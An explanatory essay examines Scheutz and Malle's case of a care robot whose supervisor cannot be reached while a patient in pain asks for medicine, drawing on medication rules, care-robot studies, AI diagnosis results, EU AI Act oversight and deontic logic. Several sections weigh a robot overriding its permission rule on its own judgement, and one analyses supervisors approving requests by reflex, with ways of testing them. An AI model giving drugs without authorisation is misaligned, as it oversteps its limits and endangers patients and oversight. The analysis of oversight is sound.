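# Elder-care robots and medication: permission, safety duties and the supervisor who cannot be reached

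## The case of a patient in pain and a supervisor who cannot be reached

Elder-care robots help older people with daily life, at home or in a care home, through tasks such as talking with them, fetching things or leading exercises. Helping with medicine is an obvious job for these robots, because many older people take several drugs a day and lose track of them. But a small mistake with medicine can do serious harm. One safeguard is to require the robot to get a human supervisor's permission before it gives the patient any medicine. This leaves open what the robot should do when the patient needs the medicine and the supervisor doesn't answer.

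### The 2014 case

Roboticist Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University and psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University pose this question through a short story in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014). Their robot, Rob, works in the home of a largely immobile patient. It prepares food, feeds the patient, makes sure the patient takes the required medicine, and alerts a remote health-care supervisor if the patient's health gets worse. It must also consult the supervisor before giving any medication. Its overarching obligation is to provide the best possible care and keep the patient's pain as low as possible.

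One morning, after a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot detects the pain in the patient's face and offers to help find a more comfortable position in bed, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot repeatedly tries and fails to reach the supervisor, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. It can either break the rule by giving the medicine without permission, which would relieve the pain, or follow the rule and leave the patient to "suffer in vain".

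Engineers use "escalation" to mean passing a decision or an alarm to a human with the authority to act on it. An escalation fails when it produces no competent human response in the time the patient has. In this case escalation fails twice, because the robot was also supposed to alert the supervisor if the patient got worse, and the same dead connection blocks that alert.

Scheutz and Malle leave the choice open. They write the conflict out in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to argue that a robot with only fixed rules will get into trouble. They guess that a human carer's decision in Rob's place would depend on how bad the pain is, and perhaps also on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders, and ability to justify the breach to the supervisor afterwards. This is a prediction about people and doesn't settle what the carer ought to do, which few families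 would want to depend on how readily a particular carer ignores orders.

Scheutz's solo paper, *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, tells the same story with a small change in wording. It calls keeping pain low a goal of the robot, while the joint paper calls it an obligation. A goal can give way to a rule without anyone doing wrong, but a robot that has two obligations and cannot meet both is answerable for whichever one it breaks.

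### What the case assumes

Scheutz and Malle stipulate that the pain medicine is harmless, in the sense that giving it would be appropriate and have no medical side effects, that the robot knows this, and that the patient has asked for it. Such stipulations are legitimate in a thought experiment, and these are useful because they leave the rule as the only obstacle to relieving the patient's pain. They also make the case easier than almost any that a real robot would meet.

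The request is the most realistic of the three. A robot with a microphone can pick up a patient's request for a painkiller, but it would still have to work out whether the patient is confused or has forgotten taking a tablet an hour ago.

It is much harder to establish that a dose is harmless. Whether one more tablet is safe depends on how many the patient has already had, when, and with what other medicines. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, expects the care plan for a painkiller of this kind to state the maximum daily dose and the minimum interval between doses. CQC also lists medicines containing paracetamol among its common examples where timing matters, presumably because doses too close together are dangerous. The robot may not be the only one giving doses, either. In Scotland, NHS Highland's *Medicines Management in Adult Care at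 Home Services Policy* (2020) says families should be warned not to give medicines at times when paid carers are due to give them, because of the risk of double dosing. Even a robot with a complete knowledge of pharmacology might not know whether the next tablet is harmless if nobody recorded what the patient's daughter gave at six o'clock.

Excruciating pain after a bad night may be the old complaint or the start of a new one, and a drug that suits the old complaint could hide the new one. The story rules out a new complaint by stipulation, but a robot at a real bedside would have to find out whether there was one.

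Malle soon described a similar case in which the drug can do harm. His article for the robotics website Robohub, *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), opens with a robot nurse whose cancer patient begs for more morphine while the supervising doctor is not available to approve it. Too much morphine can stop a person's breathing, and a patient who asks for more has already had some, so the doctor's check helps protect the patient from an overdose. An argument that Rob may give a harmless drug without permission therefore does not carry over to the robot with the morphine, even though both cases involve a patient in pain and a supervisor who cannot be reached.

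### Prescription, permission and consent

Up to three people have a say before a patient takes a medicine. The prescriber, usually a doctor, issues a prescription, which specifies the drug, the dose and when the patient should take it. The supervisor gives the robot permission, which in the robot's rule means authorisation to carry out a particular act. The patient consents by agreeing to take the medicine.

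NHS Highland requires its human carers to follow the prescriber's written direction when they administer medicines. They must consult an officer of the home-care service before doing any task outside the person's care plan. They may not force a medicine on someone who refuses it, or hide it in food or drink, regardless of what the prescriber and the officer have decided.

In the 2014 case, the patient clearly wants the medicine, but the supervisor has not given permission. Scheutz and Malle never mention a prescription, though there presumably is one, since they call the medicine appropriate. Its terms matter a good deal, because many painkillers come with an instruction to take them when needed. Kirklees Council, a local authority in the north of England, lets the person decide when to take these, provided that they stay within the maximum dose and leave the required interval between doses.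 It seems that a human carer following that guidance would check the time of the last dose and help, without telephoning anyone. Rob's rule is stricter and covers "any medication". Some of the difficulty in the story comes from that strictness, and a better rule would reduce it.

### Scheduled, as-needed and time-critical medicines

A scheduled medicine is given at fixed times, such as a blood-pressure tablet every morning. An as-needed medicine, which clinicians also call PRN (from the Latin *pro re nata*), is given when a symptom appears. CQC's examples include medicines for pain, nausea, constipation, anxiety and insomnia. A machine can give a scheduled medicine on time with a clock and a list, but somebody has to judge when an as-needed medicine is needed. CQC expects the care plan to help with that judgement by describing which signs to look for, including non-verbal ones, and what to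 try before giving a drug. Rob does well by that standard until the call fails, because it reads the patient's face and offers a change of position first.

Some medicines, whether scheduled or as-needed, are time-critical, meaning that a delayed or missed dose can cause serious harm. *Defining time critical medicines*, from Britain's Specialist Pharmacy Service, reports that there is no universally agreed definition. It cites one from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, which counts a medicine as time-critical if giving a maintenance dose more than 30 minutes early or late may cause harm or make the treatment substantially worse. Urgency also depends on why a medicine is given. Aspirin is time-critical in an acute stroke but much less so as long-term prevention. Levodopa, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, wears off quickly, so a late dose can leave the patient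 undertreated. Adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction is needed only when the reaction occurs, but it is then needed immediately.

The painkiller in the 2014 case is taken as needed, so the 30-minute test doesn't apply, because there is no scheduled time to miss. The wait still matters, and the Specialist Pharmacy Service allows that a dose may feel highly significant to a patient even when no professional would call it time-critical. But waiting for permission prolongs this patient's suffering, whereas a patient who needs adrenaline may die before the connection returns.

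### From reminding to administering

"Helping with medicines" covers tasks that ask very different things of a machine.

| Task | What the robot does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding | Tells the patient that it is time for a medicine | Finding, choosing and taking it |
| Sorting | Helps to arrange pills by day and hour in advance | Taking the right ones at the right time |
| Dispensing | Releases a set dose from a store | Filling the store; taking the dose |
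| Handing over | Brings a medicine that the patient has asked for | Deciding whether and what to take |
| Administering | Selects the medicine and the dose and gives it | Accepting or refusing it |

The line between the last two is the one that matters for Rob, and official definitions draw it in different places. The U.S. Code, in its definitions for controlled drugs, goes by the physical act: to administer is to apply the drug directly to the patient's body, by injection, inhalation, ingestion or any other means. The act must be a practitioner's, or that of an agent or the patient with the practitioner present. (Its word "dispense" is wider than the one in the table, and takes in prescribing and administering as well.)

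NHS Highland distinguishes assisting with medication from administering it by who decides on the medicine. A carer who opens a packet and gives a tablet to a person who asked for it is only assisting. Even placing the tablet in the person's mouth can count as assisting if the person clearly instructs it and the care plan provides for it. The carer is administering when they take over responsibility for choosing the medicine because the person lacks the mental capacity to choose it. A doctor must normally certify the incapacity first.

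Scheutz and Malle write of "administering" throughout, which may be the wrong word under the Highland definition. If the patient has a clear mind but cannot get out of bed, a robot that fetches the painkiller is handing it over, and the patient decides whether to take it. If the patient has advanced dementia, the same action is administering, and the robot or its supervisor has to make the judgement. The story describes the patient's mobility but not the patient's mental capacity, which is more important under this definition.

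### What care robots do in 2025 and 2026

Robots now working in private homes remind people to take their medicine. For *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support*, O'Brien (2026) visited Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire, who live with a wheeled robot they call Robbie. Brian Marquis is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Robbie prompts him to eat, drink, exercise and take his medicine. It is a Stretch 4, a model that costs nearly $30,000 and typically comes with a telescoping gripper. The robot can use the gripper to fetch a water bottle and hold it out, and it can help to read the small print on a prescription bottle. O'Brien does not describe it choosing or giving medicine.

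In September, the University of New Hampshire (UNH, 2026), which runs the project, reported that its robot had completed a series of in-home tests with positive feedback. The robot uses cameras, motion detectors and door sensors to generate prompts such as medication reminders. UNH also says the robot "ensures" that people comply with the prompts, which is a strong claim for a robot that prompts people by talking. Even prompts can be unwelcome. UNH reports that one participant asked for a daily reminder about walking shoes, then found it too intrusive.

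*Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, is programmed to support people with dementia at three levels. It can give a spoken reminder, add gestures, or lead the person to the medicine and talk them through each step. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, handles the conversation, and a vision system looks for the pill bottle.

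Twelve healthy adults from the university, nine of them in their twenties, tested the robot. Each had to find and open an empty pill bottle in a cluttered laboratory. In the first run, they searched on their own and could ask the robot for spoken hints. In the second, after a 15-minute break, the bottle was in a new place and the robot led the way and pointed. The average time to find the bottle fell from 91.8 seconds to 29.7. Participants' ratings of their workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 20.2 to 13.9, and they rated the system's usability at about 83 out of 100.

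Participants were much faster with the robot's guidance, but the guided run always came second, so some of the gain may be practice. The robot also had a map marked with places where the bottle might be, and the participants did not. The experiment compared two fixed levels of help, so it did not test whether the robot could choose between them as a person's needs changed. Participants complained about slow responses and confusing buttons for starting and stopping a recording, and those buttons would presumably trouble a person with dementia more. Gangaraju and colleagues present the study as a preliminary check before they recruit older people, and it is reasonable evidence that a robot can lead a healthy adult to a bottle. Pepper never handles a pill, and it relies on asking to find out whether somebody has swallowed one.

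Research prototypes reached the middle of the scale years ago. For *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task* (2018), Wilson, Lee and colleagues built a small robot that watches a person sort pills into a weekly grid and helps when needed. They barred the robot from ever touching the pills or the person, which is striking because Scheutz was one of them. They did this to protect the person's autonomy, holding that the robot should give only as much help as the person needs to finish the task alone.

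*A Robotic System for Autonomous Medication and Water Delivery*, by Emeli, Wagner and Kemp, describes an older Georgia Tech system that did make deliveries. A fixed station dropped Tic Tacs and a cup of water onto a mobile robot, which carried them to a volunteer. Eight of ten deliveries succeeded in the living room and five of ten in the kitchen, where three of the failures were spilled water. The volunteer had to raise a hand so that the robot could find her, and in the successful living-room runs it stopped an average of 95 centimetres away from her. Rob's patient, who is largely immobile and in severe pain, might not be able to raise a hand or reach that far.

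*Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, a 2026 review by Cui, Li and colleagues, covers 59 studies published up to April 2025. It sorts what the robots did into 16 functions, led by social interaction and cognitive training, and giving medicine is not among them. Most of the systems ran under what Cui and colleagues call supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out set tasks and relies on people to start it, keep it safe and deal with the context. The reported problems included weak fine motor control, medication errors in one study, and intermittent connections, which are also the fault in Rob's case.

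Present robots are therefore a long way from administering medicine on their own judgement. Besides better hands, they would need a reliable record of every dose from every source, some way to tell an old pain from a new one, and the authority to act, which none of these projects has tried to give them. The patient's situation is much closer to real life. Brenda Marquis now leaves her husband at home with Robbie while she buys groceries. If he fell into severe pain while she was out, a robot like Robbie could talk to him, hold out some water and help him read the label on his medicine bottle.

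## What the permission rule protects, and who may give permission

Scheutz and Malle forbid their robot to give any medicine without the supervisor's permission, but they don't say what the rule is for. Its purpose matters once the supervisor stops answering, because a robot that acts anyway gives up whatever protection the rule offered. The case for the rule has five premises:

1. The robot may misread the patient.
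2. The record of earlier doses may be out of date.
3. The drug may interact with another one.
4. A wrong dose may do harm that nobody can undo.
5. Somebody has to answer for the decision.

The conclusion that a person should approve every dose rests on the assumption that the person will catch mistakes the robot would have made.

### Testing the premises on three drugs

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is an ordinary painkiller, and morphine is a much stronger one. Insulin is a hormone that many people with diabetes inject to lower their blood sugar.

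If the robot mistakes restlessness for pain and gives a normal dose of paracetamol, it will usually do no harm, though the drug may bring down a fever that would have warned of an infection. The same mistake with morphine is worse, and the robot could also assume that a quiet patient is comfortable when they are breathing too slowly. Insulin can cause low blood sugar, which can make a person sweaty, confused and irritable. In someone with dementia, this may look like an ordinary bad morning. A glucose meter detects low blood sugar more reliably than anyone can by reading a face, so the robot's weakness with faces matters less with insulin.

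A remote supervisor can correct the robot's misreading of a patient only if they see or hear the patient. If the robot just sends a message that the patient is in pain and needs a tablet, the supervisor is relying on the reading they are supposed to check.

An out-of-date record causes trouble with all three drugs. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so the patient may have taken some that nobody recorded. One extra dose rarely hurts an adult, but several days of extra doses can damage the liver. A missing entry for morphine can be dangerous straight away. With insulin, the missing fact may be about food, since the right dose for breakfast is too much for a patient who doesn't eat it. The supervisor helps if they can find out what the record lacks, for instance by ringing the daughter who was there at six o'clock, but a supervisor who only reads the same incomplete record will probably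 make the same mistake as the robot.

Drug interactions are a weaker reason for the rule. Morphine is more dangerous with alcohol or sedatives, some diabetes tablets add to the effect of insulin, and regular paracetamol can strengthen the blood thinner warfarin. But software can check for these known combinations more reliably than a busy supervisor on the phone, and the prescriber and pharmacist should have checked for them before the first dose. The supervisor is then needed only to catch drugs added since, which is the problem of the out-of-date record again.

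Doctors can treat a morphine overdose with naloxone, an insulin overdose with glucose or glucagon, and a paracetamol overdose with acetylcysteine. Whether the harm is irreversible therefore depends largely on whether somebody notices the overdose and brings the treatment in time. An overdose of morphine or insulin can kill within hours. A paracetamol overdose allows more time, but the patient may feel well for the first day, and acetylcysteine works best within about eight hours. The premise that an overdose does irreversible harm is strongest when the supervisor can't be reached, because the lost connection that blocks the request for permission would also block a call for help. Withholding a dose can do lasting harm too, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine when the robot should wait.

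The need for somebody to be accountable for the decision is the same for all three drugs, and it would remain even if the robot never made a mistake. But it doesn't obviously require approval of every dose. A doctor who prescribes one or two tablets when needed, up to eight a day, is accountable for that instruction without being consulted about each tablet.

The argument gives good reason to ask permission before giving morphine or insulin, but much less reason to ask before giving paracetamol to a patient who has requested it, if the record of the day's doses is complete. Scheutz and Malle's rule treats all three drugs alike.

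### The argument from strong AI judgement

It has become harder to assume that the supervisor will catch the robot's mistakes. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

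The doctor or the AI receives the facts of each case in stages. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's earlier paper on the method, describes how they must choose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, which is closer to clinical work than a multiple-choice exam is.

Most of the skill comes from the underlying language models, which a robot maker could also use. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the difficult cases with a short prompt alone, and that Microsoft's system added about four percentage points. Inc. Russia reports that the newer GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without Microsoft's system.

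Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model real cases from the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors.

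Someone who wants to relax the permission rule can fairly ask why a robot with this kind of judgement should wait for a person who may have less of it. Whoever answers Rob's call is likely to be one nurse or generalist, probably with other patients to look after. A common objection to Microsoft's comparison therefore doesn't help the rule much. UA.News points out that Microsoft compared its system only with generalists working alone, while specialists or medical teams usually handle such difficult cases.

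### What a simulated case leaves out

A better objection is that Rob's task differs from the one Microsoft tested. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the exchanges took place in writing. When a file held no answer to a question, the software playing the patient could generate one. A robot at the bedside has to get its answers from a patient who may be confused, hard of hearing or in too much pain to talk, and somebody has to press on the abdomen to find out whether it is tender.

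The emergency set included only patients whom the hospital later admitted, with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. Rob's patient may have no new illness, only the usual pain after a bad night. A high score on cases that all end in a diagnosis is weak evidence of how often an AI would correctly conclude that nothing has changed.

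The test also covered only diagnosis and, as Libnanews notes, did not assess whether the treatment was safe or how the patient did afterwards. Rob already has a fair idea of what is wrong. He needs to know whether this patient can safely have this dose now, and that may depend more on whether the patient has taken a tablet nobody recorded than on medical reasoning.

Trials with real patients have begun to fill the gap. Inc. Russia reports that Google tested its AMIE system in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched in real time, and that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which consenting patients will use its system alongside normal care. Clinicians are close at hand in both studies, so neither will show how such a system performs when no clinician can be reached.

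AI judgement is probably already good enough to advise a supervisor, and on a difficult diagnosis it may well be better than the supervisor's. This weakens the claim that a human check always improves accuracy. But good AI judgement doesn't fill the gaps in an incomplete record or make a person accountable for the dose.

### Who may lawfully authorise a dose

Authorising a dose can mean two things in law. It can mean prescribing it, which doctors, suitably qualified nurses and some other professionals can do. It can also mean giving someone else the permission they may need to administer what was prescribed. Nobody at this later stage may raise the dose, even if the patient is still in pain.

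Washington State has detailed rules for this later stage. A registered nurse can delegate the giving of medicines to a nursing assistant or home care aide. The nurse must first assess the patient and find their condition stable and predictable, then teach the aide the task for that patient and supervise how the aide does it. The aide needs a state credential and special training, and can refuse. A nurse can delegate insulin injections, but not tasks that call for nursing judgement. An aide could therefore give morphine tablets at set times, but the nurse would presumably still decide whether a drowsy patient needs another one.

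Washington also has a lighter category, medication assistance, for people who know they are taking a medicine and need only practical help with it. An aide can open the bottle for them without a nurse's delegation. NHS Highland draws a similar line between assisting and administering.

English guidance relies more on the prescriber's instructions and the employer's training. *Managing medicines for adults receiving social care in the community* (2017), the home-care guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells care workers to give a medicine only if they have authorisation and clear instructions, which can be the pharmacy label on a prescribed drug. They must also have been trained and assessed as competent. For ordinary tablets, no nurse has to delegate the task to a particular worker. Insulin is different because English law allows only a suitable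 prescriber, or someone following such a prescriber's directions, to inject another person with a prescription-only medicine. Before a care worker gives insulin, a nurse normally delegates the task and trains them for it.

| | Washington State | England |
|---|---|---|
| Where a care worker's authority to give tablets comes from | A registered nurse's delegation, for a named patient | The prescriber's instructions and the employer's arrangements |
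| What must come first | The nurse's assessment of the patient; the aide's credential and training | Clear instructions; training and an assessment of competence |
| Insulin injections | A nurse may delegate them | A care worker may give them on a prescriber's directions, normally after a nurse delegates the task |
| Approval of each dose | Not generally required | Not generally required |

Relatives have more freedom in both places. A daughter can give her father his prescribed tablets without a licence or a nurse's approval, so it seems she could also tell a robot to bring them as prescribed. But she has no more power than the care worker to change the dose, and helping with tablets doesn't by itself entitle her to consent for him.

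Neither system has an obvious place for Rob. Washington's rules cover delegation to people who hold a credential, which a robot can't. A nurse who presses "approve" is perhaps better described as giving the medicine herself with a machine, as she might with an infusion pump, although a pump, unlike Rob, doesn't judge whether the patient looks uncomfortable. Scheutz and Malle call the person Rob contacts a health-care supervisor but don't specify a profession. The profession matters because a nurse can compare the request with the prescription and question the patient, while a call-centre operator with no clinical training could do little more than read the request.

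A nurse in Washington who delegates a task supervises it but doesn't expect a call before every tablet. Rob's stricter rule is reasonable until someone shows that the robot is as dependable as a trained aide.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the maker of a system the Act classes as high-risk must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system in a safe state. They also need to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

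Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. It requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. For other systems, oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A rule like Rob's is one way to comply. Having a nurse who watches the robot and can stop it might be another, at least for low-risk medicines.

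The idea of a safe state is hard to apply to this robot. An industrial arm that stops moving is usually safe. If Rob stops, a patient in pain is still in pain, and a patient who needs insulin keeps getting worse. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to halt the robot but has no rule for what the robot should do if the overseer is missing.

Whether the article covers a robot depends on the robot's purpose. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A robot that selects and gives medicines would almost certainly be such a device. One that only reminds people to take their tablets might not be a medical device.

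The Act also puts duties on whoever uses a high-risk system professionally. A home-care company that supplied Rob would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A family that bought its own robot would have no such duty, because the Act exempts personal use. The manufacturer would still have to make oversight possible, but nobody would have to make sure a competent person was on call.

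These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this to 2 August 2028. It also moves the date for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency calls, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

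### What nurses and nursing assistants would allow

Among the people who would work with such robots, intensive-care nurses want the strictest limits. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 38 intensive-care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed five scenarios, including one in which an AI gives persuasive but misleading advice. They did not want robots to give medicines on their own. One nurse thought this might become possible later under his supervision, and another would not let a robot into a patient's room without him. But the nurses welcomed help with dose calculations, paperwork and transport, as long as they stayed in control.

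Nursing assistants in China made a similar distinction. For *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026), An, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 31 of them in five care facilities in Chengdu. One assistant described constant worry about mistakes in handing out medicines, and hoped a robot could sort the medicines by person, dose and time. Others doubted that a robot would cope with residents' behaviour. One said that some residents cry out at a light touch, sometimes from pain and sometimes for attention, and asked how a robot would tell the difference. Another feared what would happen if a resident gave a wrong instruction about something serious. This assistant also asked who would be at fault if a robot detected danger but raised no alarm, since the robot can't take responsibility.

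*Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026) reports interviews with 16 nurses at a Singapore hospital. The interviewers mentioned medicine delivery as one example of a robot's work, but the published findings include little about medicines and are more useful on supervision. One nurse said that staff must know how to override a faulty robot and take over, and another worried about relying on robots too much.

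A larger survey suggests that carrying medicines is much less controversial than giving them. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. The American group gave a robot that transports medicines and other supplies an average overall rating of 5.8 out of 7, and the Mexican and Chilean group gave it 6.2. Some participants still raised concerns about dependability and the need for human oversight.

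Staff will let a robot sort medicines or calculate a dose, though either task can go as badly wrong as giving the medicine. If the robot puts the wrong tablet in the Tuesday compartment, the patient could be given the wrong medicine that day. Presumably staff allow these tasks because a person still looks at the tablet before the patient swallows it. Rob's supervisor is remote and can't do that. The nurse who wanted to be in the room would probably object to Rob even if the supervisor answered every call.

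These studies are better evidence of what staff would accept than of what is safe. Most participants had little or no experience of the technology. In Istanbul, 92% had rarely or never used AI for problems at work, and only four of the Chengdu assistants had used a robot directly, none for medicines. The Singapore interviews took place between October 2023 and June 2024, before the recent advances in AI diagnosis. The nurses in both hospital studies were young and worked on wards where a colleague is usually nearby. None of the studies covered a patient who is alone at home with a robot when the supervisor doesn't answer, a situation in which insisting on a nurse in the room would mean the patient gets no medicine.

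### When approval becomes a habit

Sengul and colleagues conclude that nurses should do more than give final approval to what a machine proposes. A supervisor who handles dozens of sensible requests a day could easily end up just approving them. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people get so many prompts that they click "approve" by reflex.

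A made-up example shows the damage. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 requests in a year and ten of them are wrong. If the supervisor catches eight, the patient gets two wrong doses. If the supervisor approves everything, the patient gets all ten, as would happen without the rule, and has also waited for permission 1,000 times. In general, the number of wrong doses is the number of wrong requests multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. When that share reaches 100%, approval is no longer evidence that the dose is right.

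Habitual approval doesn't really secure accountability either. The person named in the log never considered the dose, so they can be blamed for a decision they didn't make. They may have information that would have changed their answer, such as a call from the daughter that morning, and never use it. The rule may even do harm if the robot's designers become less careful because they believe somebody is checking.

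Better robots could lead supervisors to read requests less carefully. A supervisor who sees one bad request in ten has a reason to read them all. If only one in a thousand is bad, months may go by without a mistake, and careful reading starts to feel pointless.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a way to detect this in banks that use AI agents. They count an agent as working under human approval only if the logs show that people take time over requests and sometimes change or reject them. If the logs show reflexive approval, they put the agent in a more autonomous category, regardless of its settings. They also suggest occasionally sending the reviewer a deliberately wrong request, blocking it before it takes effect, and recording whether the reviewer notices.

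The paper is a working draft about finance, but its method would carry over to medicines fairly easily. A care company could test supervisors by having the robot ask to give paracetamol only two hours after the last dose, while software keeps the tablet in the store whatever the supervisor decides. A supervisor who approved several of these requests in a row would not be protecting patients. The company would have to tell supervisors that it runs such tests, and make sure the tests didn't delay a real request from a patient in pain.

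Asking less often would also help. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting an agent's actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For Rob, the software could refuse any dose above the daily maximum, allow a requested paracetamol within the limits (in effect, permission given in advance), and call the supervisor about morphine or an odd glucose reading. The supervisor would then get fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve thought. The scheme is a design proposal without test results, and it works only if the software classifies each dose correctly, which for paracetamol again requires a complete record.

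How much protection a patient loses when the supervisor doesn't answer therefore depends partly on how the supervisor handles requests when they do answer. If they normally ask questions and sometimes refuse, an unanswered call removes a safeguard. The patient is hardly less safe without a supervisor who has approved every request for a year without reading it, although the robot still lacks permission.

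## Whether the robot's duties really conflict

Scheutz and Malle argue, in seven lines of deontic logic, that a robot without permission to medicate a patient in pain has two duties and cannot meet both. The argument is valid, but it depends on two premises that are open to doubt, one about what the permission rule requires and one about what the patient's pain requires.

### The derivation

Deontic logic adds O ("it is obligatory that") and ◇ ("it is physically possible that") to the standard logical symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if ... then"). Scheutz and Malle write *administer(R,H,M)* for robot R administering medicine M to human H. In the table, *give* stands for that act, *permission* means that the robot has permission to do it, and *pain* means that the human is in pain.

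| Line | Formula | In words | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬permission → O¬give | If the robot has no permission, it ought not to give the medicine | Rule (the ban) |
| 2 | pain → O give | If the patient is in pain, the robot ought to give the medicine | Rule (the pain rule) |
| 3 | ¬permission | The robot has no permission | Fact |
| 4 | pain | The patient is in pain | Observation |
| 5 | O¬give | The robot ought not to give the medicine | Lines 1 and 3 |
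| 6 | O give | The robot ought to give the medicine | Lines 2 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬◇(give ∧ ¬give) | The robot cannot both give it and not give it | Logic |

This is not yet a contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out, the contradictory of "the robot ought to give" is "it is not the case that the robot ought to give", or ¬O give. Line 5 is a different statement, "the robot ought not to give", or O¬give. Someone who has promised to be in two places at noon can't keep both promises, but we can describe their situation without contradicting ourselves.

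The contradiction comes from adding a principle of deontic consistency. Scheutz and Malle write it as ¬O⊥, where ⊥ stands for any statement that cannot be true, so the principle rules out a duty to do the logically impossible. Lines 5 and 6 together give O(give ∧ ¬give), a duty of this kind. This step relies on agglomeration, the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration to allow for real moral conflicts. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, finds a complete rejection too crude and would let duties combine only where "ought implies can" allows it. On either view, Rob's two duties do not combine. But another version of the consistency principle, OA → ¬O¬A, produces a contradiction without agglomeration. Applied to line 6, it gives ¬O¬give, which is the negation of line 5.

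A designer can't resolve the problem by dropping only the consistency principle and accepting the conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), if the rest of the standard system stays in place, a single pair of conflicting duties makes everything obligatory. Any statement follows from the contradiction *give ∧ ¬give*, and in the standard system whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so Rob would have a duty to do anything, including throwing the tablets away.

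The ban and the pain rule clash only when we add the facts in lines 3 and 4. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Rob's rules pass this test, because they never clash in a world where the supervisor always answers and always agrees. A designer who checked only the rules would find nothing wrong, so the check also has to cover mornings when those facts hold.

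Line 3 also applies both when nobody answers and when the supervisor, a nurse, answers, asks about the last dose and says no. The robot lacks permission in both cases, so even in the second, the derivation ends with a duty to give a medicine that the nurse has just refused. Few people would call that case a dilemma, which suggests that the pain rule is too strong as written.

### The escape through "ought implies can"

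Scheutz and Malle also consider the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can", written OA → ◇A. Together with agglomeration, this principle makes any dilemma contradictory. If the robot ought to do A and ought to do B, then by agglomeration it ought to do both, so by Kant's principle it can do both, but by assumption it can't.

They then suggest that Rob might use the same principle to reason its way out:

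1. The robot ought to obtain permission.
2. If it ought to, it can.
3. The supervisor is out of reach, so it can't.
4. The robot therefore drops the duty to obtain permission.
5. It can then also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission.

The robot would keep a note of this reasoning, to justify itself to the supervisor later.

The first four steps work for anyone who accepts the principle that "ought implies can". Scheutz and Malle assert the last step without deriving it, and the principle doesn't support it. The principle requires only that the robot be able to obey the ban, and it can, by leaving the tablet where it is. Similarly, if a driver's licence runs out while the licensing office is shut, nobody would blame the driver for failing to renew it that day, but it would still be illegal to drive.

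Dropping the duty to obtain permission doesn't affect the dilemma, because that duty appears nowhere in the seven lines. Applying the principle to the two duties that do appear there shows at most that the robot can't have both. The logic doesn't determine whether the robot should keep the duty to give the medicine and drop the ban, or do the reverse.

One possible defence of the last step rests on a doubtful claim about the ban's purpose, that it exists only to make the robot ask and so has no point when asking is useless. If the ban is there to prevent doses that nobody has checked, a dose given while the connection is down is one of them. The defence seems more plausible for the drug in the story, which is harmless by stipulation. But then the drug's harmlessness is what justifies the dose, and the robot could have used the same reason to skip the call when the connection was working.

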